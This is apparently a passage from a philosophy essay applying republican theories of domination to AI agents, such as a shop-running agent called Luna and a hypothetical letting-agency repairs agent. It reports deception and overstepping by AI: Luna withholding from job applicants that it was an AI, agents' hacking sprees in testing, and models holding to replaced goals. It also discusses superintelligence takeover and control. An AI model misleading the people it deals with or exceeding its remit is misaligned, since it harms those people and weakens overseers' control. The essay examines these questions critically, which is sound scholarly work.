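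A republican would ask whether Luna could become strict without anyone stopping it, and would be no more reassured by its pleasant temper than by a slaveholder's kindness. Luna couldn't become strict unchecked about dismissals, but it probably could about the Sunday shift.

### Does Luna know what it can do to people?

Pettit requires a dominator to be aware of its power to interfere. For software, we can ask whether an agent represents that it can grant or refuse something to the person it is dealing with, and whether that representation affects what it does. Philosophers dispute whether awareness requires experience, but this functional test doesn't depend on the answer.

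Chai and Railton say this would involve, among other things, an agent representing the behaviours available to it, assigning them expected values, and choosing on that basis. A robot vacuum cleaner does a little of this when it learns a room's layout and decides when to start, but it doesn't represent anyone it could refuse. A CV screener that gives scores out of ten may be in a similar position if its prompt doesn't explain what the scores are for.

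Luna represents much more. It wrote rules about dismissal before it had any employees. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from thirteen days after the shop opened, contrasts the shop with a simulation and mentions "real employees, real consequences". Language models write such statements easily, so the post shows that Luna can describe its position, but not that the description affects how it treats people.

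Luna's dealings with job applicants are better evidence. It didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless someone asked. It explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because disclosing it would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. A model's explanation of its behaviour can be wrong, but if this one is right, Luna withheld the information because it predicted that some people would turn the job down if they knew their boss was an AI.

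This seems closer to interference than the dismissal was, because Luna, without being prompted, misrepresented the job to some applicants by leaving out a large part of what the work involved. The harm was limited, since Luna told the truth when an applicant remarked that its camera was off, and anyone who disliked the arrangement could leave once they found out.

Luna's power seems to have affected its behaviour much less with the late employee. Luna presumably still represented itself as the manager, since it issued warnings. Yet even after the employee had been late seventeen times, Luna did not recall the rule it had written for exactly this situation. Its position resembles that of the man with the deeds to his neighbour's house, except that Luna had once known about the rule and then lost track of it. A message from the lab was enough to make Luna aware of the rule again, which supports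 Kolodny's point that such a power is likely to come to light.

Claudius made the opposite mistake when it offered a security job that it couldn't give. Awareness of a power isn't enough if the power doesn't exist. But Pettit, following Thomas Hobbes, adds that being believed to have a power is itself a form of power. An employee who thought Claudius could hire and fire might have begun to defer to it, which would have given it some influence until a colleague corrected the mistake.

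Developers could test for this kind of awareness. They could give two copies of Luna the same message from a late employee, and tell only one copy that it can recommend dismissal. If that copy replied more sternly than the other, or if only that copy mentioned the employee's future at the shop, the power would be shaping how Luna treats the employee. Andon Labs has already replayed the dismissal on seven leading models, so such an experiment is practical.

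### Agents inside AI companies

Agents at AI companies write code and run experiments, often for hours at a time, and keep notes and project files that the next session can read. They have a lot of latitude in how they do a task. Clark mentions agents' "propensity to go on wild hacking sprees in testing sessions", so they sometimes take more latitude than anyone intended.

But people still set most of the goals, and the agents have little power over the people around them. An agent that reviews code can hold up a colleague's work, but the colleague can ask a person to review it instead. An agent would have more power if it decided whose experiments ran first on the company's chips. A researcher whose experiments always waited would publish less and might lose their job, so they would have good reason to try to please the agent.

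Companies test for other dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the model Luna was running at the time of the dismissal, describes tests for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions where the consequences are severe. A model could do well on all these tests and still treat a particular researcher badly for months.

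### How the four compare

In the table, "present" means a system shows the feature in ordinary use, "partial" means it does so only sometimes or within narrow limits, and "absent" means it lacks the feature or there is no good evidence that it has it.

| System | Lasting memory and goals | Preferences stable across roles | Freedom from human review | Gatekeeping power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer or CV screener | Absent: it meets each applicant once and keeps a score at most | Partial: it favours certain prose, but a new role can change its verdict | Partial: a recruiter decides, often from the software's summary | Present: it affects who gets a job |
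| Personal assistant | Present: it follows its user's affairs over time | Absent: it mostly wants what its user wants | Partial: it acts unprompted, but its user can withdraw access | Partial: it filters what its user sees and can occasionally affect strangers |
| Agent running a shop | Partial: it keeps records and a standing goal, but lost track of its handbook | Partial: it was lenient under several models, but similar models were ruthless in simulations | Partial: the lab reviews dismissals but leaves most smaller decisions alone | Present: it hires people and sets their shifts, though only a few people |
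| Agent inside an AI company | Partial: its notes carry over, but people set its tasks | Absent: its instructions explain most of what it aims at | Partial: people read some of its work and direct the rest | Absent: its colleagues decide what to do with its results |

The shop agent is the only one with no feature marked "absent", but most of its features are marked "partial", so it is still far from being a master. The preferences column is the least certain because it depends on experiments with different models in artificial settings.

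### Why gates and memory end up in different systems

Gates and memory rarely occur together because different customers pay for them. Employers and banks want software that handles many people, treats similar cases alike and produces refusals they can defend in court. Software that remembered applicants and acted on its impressions of them would make all of this harder. So lenders mostly still use scoring models, and employers who use language models tend to ask them narrow questions.

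People who get a personal assistant, by contrast, want it to know their habits and act while they're busy, and they give it access to their accounts because it works on their behalf.

The airline credit shows that the features can be split between the two parties to a conversation. Muse had information about the customer's affairs and pursued the customer's goal, while the airline decided whether to extend the credit. One Useful Thing predicts that assistants like Muse will negotiate for better deals and overwhelm companies' customer service agents.

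An agent that runs a shop needs both, which is why Luna comes closest. But AI-run shops aren't yet good businesses. Luna's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, NDTV reports, and at that rate the rest would last about eight more months. Mona's café made a little over $5,700 in sales in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Businesses that lose money this quickly won't employ many people.

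### What would bring them together

Customer service may be the most likely route to an agent with all four features. Suppose an energy company gives its agent a memory of every customer and lets it decide who gets more time to pay. This would make commercial sense, since a customer who always pays in the end deserves more patience than one who never does. But the agent would then keep a record of each household, have discretion over a basic need, and make thousands of decisions a day that nobody reviews. A customer who fell behind on her heating bill would have a reason to be careful about how she spoke to it.

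Agents could also gain power through promotion. *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a study that found AI agents on company organisation charts. An agent that replaces a middle manager may take over the power to approve leave, set shifts and write appraisals along with the job. The Next Web reports that Skan AI has raised $63 million to watch how office staff work and build agents that copy them.

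On the technical side, an agent like Luna mainly needs to find the right rule without a reminder. Procedures and a better memory would each make it more reliable, but with different effects on the people under it. Anthropic got some of its best results by making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, which left it less to decide. A better memory would leave an agent's discretion as wide as before. With a perfect memory, Luna would have warned the late employee months earlier, but it would also have remembered every complaint anyone made about it.

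Human review would also have to weaken, and growth alone could weaken it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the lab's vending machine network was small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction. A chain of a thousand shops couldn't do that, and might give the work to another agent like Seymour Cash.

People subject to an automated gatekeeper can resist its power. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that looks for vandalism on Wikipedia and sometimes overrules human editors. After contributors objected, its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. This comes close to what Pettit asks for, because contributors gained some control over the program's power. But they could argue with the developers in public, which rejected job applicants or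 tenants usually have nowhere to do.

Several kinds of evidence would show that an agent had all four features. It would act against someone without a prompt, which Luna hasn't yet done to an employee, and its decision would stand. It would treat people differently because of their history with it, which removing a memory could reveal. The same person would get the same treatment when another company used the model in a different role. And when people appealed, reviewers would almost never change the result, even when independent judges thought it was wrong.

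The behaviour of the people under the agent would also be evidence. The baristas in Stockholm keep a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see the strange things Mona has ordered. Staff who feared their manager would be unlikely to do this, although a brave employee might. If the baristas took the shelf down because those who laughed at it were getting fewer shifts, that would be much better evidence of domination than anything that has happened at Luna's shop.

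## Would the dominator be the agent or the company that runs it?

Suppose Helen's letting agency had an agent with all four features: it remembers her, has the same goals in every role, answers to no reviewer, and decides when her heating gets fixed. Many people would still say that she is in the power of the letting agency, which chose the agent and can switch it off. On this view her situation is not new, because companies have always acted on their tenants through staff and rules, and now they also do so through agents.

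### The bank behind the algorithm

Sparks and Jayaram raise this objection against their own defence of automated officials. Someone with discretion could choose a system that shares their priorities, and its decisions would then extend their will. Rulers can use laws the same way. In their example, a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets loans. Customers have no say over who runs the bank, can't contest its decisions, and may not accept the reasons behind them. The algorithm therefore encodes the bankers' interests and carries out their will.

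Sparks and Jayaram still see some gain in this. A rule the bankers fix in advance reflects their will about loans in general, but not about any one customer. They quote Lovett, who says people living under known rules "need not go out of their way to curry favor" with the powerful. For example, if the bank refuses everyone with less than two years in their job, an applicant has no reason to flatter anybody.

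That gain disappears when a language-model agent has to apply a vague standard, as with the nurse between jobs. The bankers have never thought about her case, so the agent has only their general wish to be repaid to go on and must decide the rest itself. The more it has to decide itself, the weaker the objection becomes.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, gives a fuller argument that the dominators are people. Maas distinguishes those who shape a system, meaning its developers and the organisations that use it, from those it affects. Maas uses the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition of dependence, in which one party depends on another if it can't reach its goal unless the other acts. A loan applicant depends on the bank to approve her loan, so the bank has power over her. If the bank uses a system that has learned its own way of sorting applicants, it may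 also be hard to say why the system refused her or who should answer for the refusal. Her dependence and this lack of accountability together create the potential for domination.

The domination is worse if there is only one bank, or if the applicant needs the money for a house rather than just to have some savings. It is less bad if the bank makes one person answerable for everything the system decides.

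Maas calls it "short-hand" to say that a system interferes or dominates, because people build every system and other people interpret its output. But a hired manager can dominate his staff even though other people stand behind him. Castelfranchi's definition applies to agents in general, so if Helen needs a plumber and only the repairs agent can book one, she depends on it as long as it counts as an agent. Maas says in a footnote that we can think of an algorithmic system as an agent because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with. That is a weak test, since a lift does the same, but an AI agent with lasting goals would also meet List's much stricter conditions. Maas's argument shows that the letting agency has power over Helen, but it doesn't show that the software has none.

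### The overseer and the corporation

A person can dominate others while someone above dominates him. A Roman landowner who lived in the city would leave his farm to an overseer, the *vilicus*. The owner wanted a good harvest and no trouble, but the overseer decided who did the heaviest work and who could rest, so the other slaves had reason to study his moods. The overseer was usually a slave himself, and the owner could demote or sell him.

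The farm slaves were in the power of both the owner, who could sell them, and the overseer, who could immediately make their lives miserable. If the owner had dictated every order, the overseer would only have been relaying the owner's orders. The overseer dominated the slaves to the extent that the owner left decisions to him.

An AI agent with wide latitude would be in a similar position. Its operator could rewrite its goals or delete it. That could wrong the agent if it has interests that matter, but Helen's position would be the same either way. She would be subject to the agent in the decisions the letting agency left to it, and to the agency in everything else.

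One objection to this comparison is that the overseer's character was already formed when the landowner found him, whereas a developer trains a model and an operator writes its instructions. Perhaps the agent's will belongs to the developer and operator because they made it.

List compares AI systems with corporations. On List's account, a firm has goals of its own, even though people found it, write its rules and fill every post, and even if its members disagree deeply about where it should be going. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is then not just shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend, whereas Maas treats talk of dominating systems as shorthand. List even suggests that we can regard group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence.

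Something people made can therefore have goals that are not simply theirs. If nobody at the letting agency or the developer wants complainers to wait longer, we can't predict Helen's wait from what those people want, so we need to know what the agent is trying to do.

In one respect, an AI agent is more separate from its makers than a company is from its members. A company can mistreat Helen only through people, any of whom might refuse, warn her or tell a journalist. The agent can put her last without anyone at the letting agency taking part or finding out.

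### Whose decision was it?

To tell whether a particular decision belongs to the operator or the agent, we can ask whether the operator could have foreseen, directed and reversed it.

Foreseeing the decision means that someone who knew the agent's instructions and read Helen's request could have predicted that she would wait. Knowing that the agent will sometimes treat people badly isn't enough. Directing it means that the operator could have got a different result by asking for one. This isn't guaranteed, since some models in the experiments on goal drift kept pursuing an old goal after their operator replaced it. Reversing it means that the operator would have learned of the decision in time and could have changed it.

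| Decision | Foreseen? | Directed? | Reversed? | Whose power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's program refuses everyone with less than two years in their job | Yes | Yes | Yes | The bank's |
| The agent makes complainers wait because the landlord told it to | Yes | Yes | Yes | The landlord's |
| Luna recommends dismissing an employee after its lab prompts it to think again | Partly | Largely | Yes | Mainly the lab's |
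| The agent works out for itself that Helen should wait, and nobody notices | No | Only if somebody had known to ask | Only on paper | The agent's, within the limits that the letting agency sets |

The answers will often be mixed, and whether the operator could reverse the decision matters most. A letting agency that would reliably catch and undo its agent's bad decisions keeps the agent in check, even if it foresaw none of them. But if the agency can't stop the agent, predicting exactly how it will treat Helen gives the agency no control over it.

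Domination doesn't require interference, so the test must also cover decisions the agent hasn't made. If the agent has treated Helen well for three years, we should still ask whether the letting agency would have noticed and stepped in if the agent had started treating her badly.

The test doesn't settle who is to blame. Sparks and Jayaram point out that the further designers are from a decision, the more easily they can claim that they couldn't have foreseen it, and that this claim is sometimes true and sometimes a poor excuse. A firm that lets an agent control people's heating and never looks at the results deserves blame for what follows, even if it predicted none of it. Similarly, a landowner who left a brutal overseer in charge was still to blame, even though the overseer also dominated the slaves.

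### Would good values remove the charge?

A developer might reply that it has trained its agent to be fair and kind, so Helen has nothing to fear. Slaveholders defended themselves in the same way, and republican theorists reject that defense. Pettit makes an exception only when something internal makes the power holder unable to interfere. Otherwise he wants outside checks, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either remove the option of interfering, replace it, or put it "cognitively off the menu".

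An operator could build all three into the repairs system. If other software sends a plumber automatically after two days, the agent can no longer delay Helen for a week. If every late repair triggers a report to a tenants' committee, the agent can no longer delay her quietly. And if the letting agency keeps complaints to the council out of the agent's records, the agent can't punish the people who complained, because it doesn't know who they are.

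Trained values are harder to classify. The developer instils them from outside, but afterwards they work as a person's character does. A slaveholder raised to be gentle can still whip the people he enslaves. Similarly, training that only makes an agent inclined to treat tenants fairly does not reduce its power over them.

Training that made an agent unable to mistreat tenants might count as the disabling bar. Developers can check whether an agent is unable to mistreat tenants or only disinclined to by running it thousands of times in different roles and under different pressures, which is easier than checking the same thing in a slaveholder. If a new prompt is enough to make the agent cruel, as a prompt reversed many of Gemma's preferences in the persona experiments, its kindness was only an inclination. If no prompt makes it cruel, that is some evidence that it can't be, though the testers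 may have missed one that would work. Even then, if the developer can retrain the agent whenever it likes, Helen still relies on the developer's goodwill.

Some writers in the republican tradition think that Pettit gives character too little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Melvin Rogers's work on nineteenth-century black American republicans, including Martin Delany and David Walker. Rogers argues that laws restraining white Americans were necessary but not enough, because white Americans also had to stop seeing black people as worth less. If he is right, it would matter whether training had left an agent with less regard for some tenants than for others, even with good checks in place. This is a reason to want good values as well as outside checks, but not to replace the checks.

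### A friendly superintelligence

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the case against kind masters to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every area. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it will care about our interests. Sparrow replies that we would still be in the position of pets, even if our owner were kind.

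Sparrow considers a superintelligence that asks people what they want before it acts. For republicans, a powerful state is acceptable only if it has to justify itself to its citizens and they can stop it when its reasons don't convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. A friendly superintelligence might justify itself to us. But the people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so it would listen to us only because it wanted to. Sparrow expects that we would then try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them.

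He also considers building an AI that could never want to act against us. This would preserve our freedom if it worked, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He is also unsure whether something with such limits on its desires would still be an agent. Making its desires permanent would also make permanent any mistake its makers had made about what is good for us. He concludes that if the risk is real, we have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

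Sparrow's point about kindness applies to the repairs agent, since the agent's good nature doesn't make Helen any less dependent on it. But his case for halting research assumes that nobody could overrule the AI, and the letting agency can switch its agent off. For agents like this one, the sensible response is to make sure that somebody will switch the agent off when a tenant needs them to.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this would have to be bad. Luck points out that Sparrow's reasoning also seems to apply to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in our choices at any time, and we could neither overthrow God nor look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, we should hope there is no God, even one who never intervenes. Anyone who would be glad if God existed must reject one of Sparrow's premises,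 and Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free.

To support this, Luck describes two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people become rich and powerful, and they become so corrupt that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal freedom", meaning as much freedom as we can have while something could still step in for the right reasons. Similarly, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't care properly for children without some power to interfere at will, so the aim should be to dominate children as little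 as possible.

The example of the two futures shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity. Republicans can agree, since they want laws that stop slaveholders. Luck needs a case in which unchecked power does better than checked power. This may be one, because people corrupt enough to commit an atrocity would have used any check on the AI to switch it off. But the AI must then recognise the right reasons, and the people it overrules can't correct it if it gets them wrong.

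The comparison with parents gives Luck less support. Luck partly recognises this, noting that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Courts can also take a child away from abusive parents, and most children grow up. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator anyway.

If Luck is right, good values can make domination worth accepting when the alternative is a catastrophe, but it is still domination. A letting agency couldn't plausibly use this argument, because allowing tenants to appeal against late repairs wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

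AI systems might also restrain one another. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions that systems that care about people could set up institutions to limit what other AI systems can do to people. These limits would be external to each system they restrained. That might be enough for Lovett but not for Pettit, because people would not control the institutions and would depend on the goodwill of the systems running them.

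### Does every capable agent dominate?

Calling AI agents dominators may stretch the term too far. Philosophers call this worry "cheap domination", and Friedman's complaint that Pettit counts too many people as dominators is one version of it. AI agents make the worry more pressing. A coding assistant could delete its user's files, and an agent that manages someone's diary could cancel a hospital appointment. If every such capacity counted as domination, millions of people would already be dominated, and the term would not help explain what is wrong with Helen's position.

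The threat of prison answers Friedman's case of the carer, but it works less well for AI, because we can't assume that an agent minds being punished. The law has to reach the agent through its operator. A likely fine gives the operator a reason to restrain the agent, but does little if the operator can't see what the agent is doing. So an AI agent's power over a patient may be harder to dismiss as domination than a human carer's, even if both are equally able to do harm.

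The philosopher Christopher McCammon would narrow the charge differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks dominators can replace another person's will with their own by making it worse for that person to refuse than to go along. An agent that can leave Helen without heating in January has that power, but one that sorts her photographs doesn't. His account seems not to cover an assistant that hides most of the available flats from her, because she can't give in to a threat she doesn't know about. Pettit's definition does cover this case, because he counts misrepresentation as interference.

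Ian Shapiro doubts that a bully equally dominates everyone he could hurt. He imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat up only the black ones. It sounds odd to say that this bully dominates the white children just as much. Similarly, if the repairs agent delays only the tenants who complain, one might say that it dominates only them.

But a white child doesn't avoid the bully by behaving in a certain way, whereas a tenant avoids the agent's policy by keeping quiet and would lose that protection if she rang the council. The policy therefore gives everyone in the building a reason to watch what they say.

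Even after these answers, the charge of domination is serious when an agent can interfere with something people need, neither law nor software reliably prevents this, and people can't easily go elsewhere. The charge normally doesn't apply to the coding assistant, because the user can keep copies of their files and stop using it.

### The mugger in the park

Gädeke, who locates domination in laws and norms, doubts that even real threats always amount to domination. She imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He can overpower both men and women, so on Pettit's definition he seems to dominate everyone there. Maas notes that it is hard to say when this domination begins, or whether it covers people the mugger never notices. Gädeke argues that the men are not dominated, because society would punish the mugger for attacking them, but that the women are, because society already gave them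 a lower standing before he entered the park.

In a clearer example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he can do what he likes to his victim, but it would be strange to call him the dominator. He has only what Gädeke calls an "opportunistic capacity to interfere". The law treats him as property, and everyone around him will help to recapture him.

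On this view, power counts as domination only if laws or customs back it. The agent that removed strangers from the Pilates waiting list was like the mugger, because nobody had given it the right to decide who could attend. An agent that broke into a council's housing records and moved families down the list would be far more dangerous, but it would not be dominating them either, because it would also lack that backing.

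The repairs agent needs no such skill. When it puts Helen last, the plumber goes to another flat, the manager tells her the system sets the order, and her neighbours assume she must wait her turn. Her lease might say the agent's decision is final. A simple model with this backing would dominate her more than a far more capable one without it. The decisive change would therefore be institutions authorising an agent's decisions, and greater capability would matter mainly by making them more willing to do so.

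Some workplaces already come close to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the economist Yanis Varoufakis on warehouse and delivery workers whose "algo-bosses" set their workloads, cut their hours or dismiss them, and who typically have no way to object. These systems don't have to be clever to have this effect, because the company treats their output as its own decision.

For the same reason, a strict follower of Gädeke might say that the software is not the dominator, because it acts only on the company's standing and has none of its own. It can't own the building or take a tenant to court. To dominate in its own right, it might need a legal status that people had to respect. List tentatively supports giving AI systems limited rights and legal personhood under certain conditions, alongside responsibility for what they do. If Gädeke is right, a reform meant to make agents answerable could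 also give them the standing they need to dominate people.

Her view has trouble with gangsters. A mob boss who demands protection money has no legal backing, and he doesn't ask the shopkeeper to regard him as a rightful authority. Rafeeq Hasan accepts that such a boss doesn't dominate. Blunt thinks he does, because he has enough power to make the rules of the relationship and give the shopkeeper an inferior place in it. A superintelligence that seized power illegally would be like the mob boss, and it would be hard to accept that it dominated humanity only once people came to regard its rule as legitimate. Social backing is therefore probably not necessary for domination, but the agents that companies deploy get most of their power from it.

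### Which remedy fits?

If the letting agency is the dominator, the law should put duties on it. Maas thinks these need outside enforcement, since companies can adopt ethical guidelines for show and ignore them. Consultation needs enforcement too, because a developer who consults people only when it suits him is, for Maas, somewhat like a dictator who treats his subjects well because he feels like it. The European Union's AI Act leaves room for this by telling companies to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant". Maas would have the law require an independent person in the design process, who would advise on whom to consult and check that developers took the answers seriously. Developers would also have to publish what people told them, and those people could object to how the developers had used it. For Helen, this might mean a tenants' representative whom the letting agency couldn't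 dismiss. Maas also suggests exploring shared ownership, which could let tenants control the system directly.

If the agent dominates Helen by using the discretion the company gives it, these duties help only as far as the company can control the agent. The law would also have to limit the agent itself, for example by setting automatic deadlines for repairs, giving it fewer tools, or forbidding operators to let it see who has complained. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to act as moral agents, somebody else takes on the liability, or both. Republicans would trust liability more, since an agent that acts morally still has power over Helen, while a firm that pays for its agent's wrongs has a reason to watch it. Sparrow's remedy for an AI that nobody could control is not to build it.

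Helen can use rights to contest decisions and to leave without knowing who is dominating her. If a tribunal can order the letting agency to mend her boiler by Friday, the order binds the agent, the manager and the company. The tribunal has to act quickly because, as Sparks and Jayaram observe, a decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it. A right to end her lease early would also help, as long as the next landlord didn't use the same agent.

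Gädeke's account makes the agent less important. Maas points out that closing a park at midnight would prevent some muggings without improving the standing of women. Similarly, banning the repairs agent would put Helen back under a human manager with the same authority over her heating. To change her position, the law would have to limit what a landlord can decide alone, whoever or whatever decides for him, and require other people to take her seriously when she objects.
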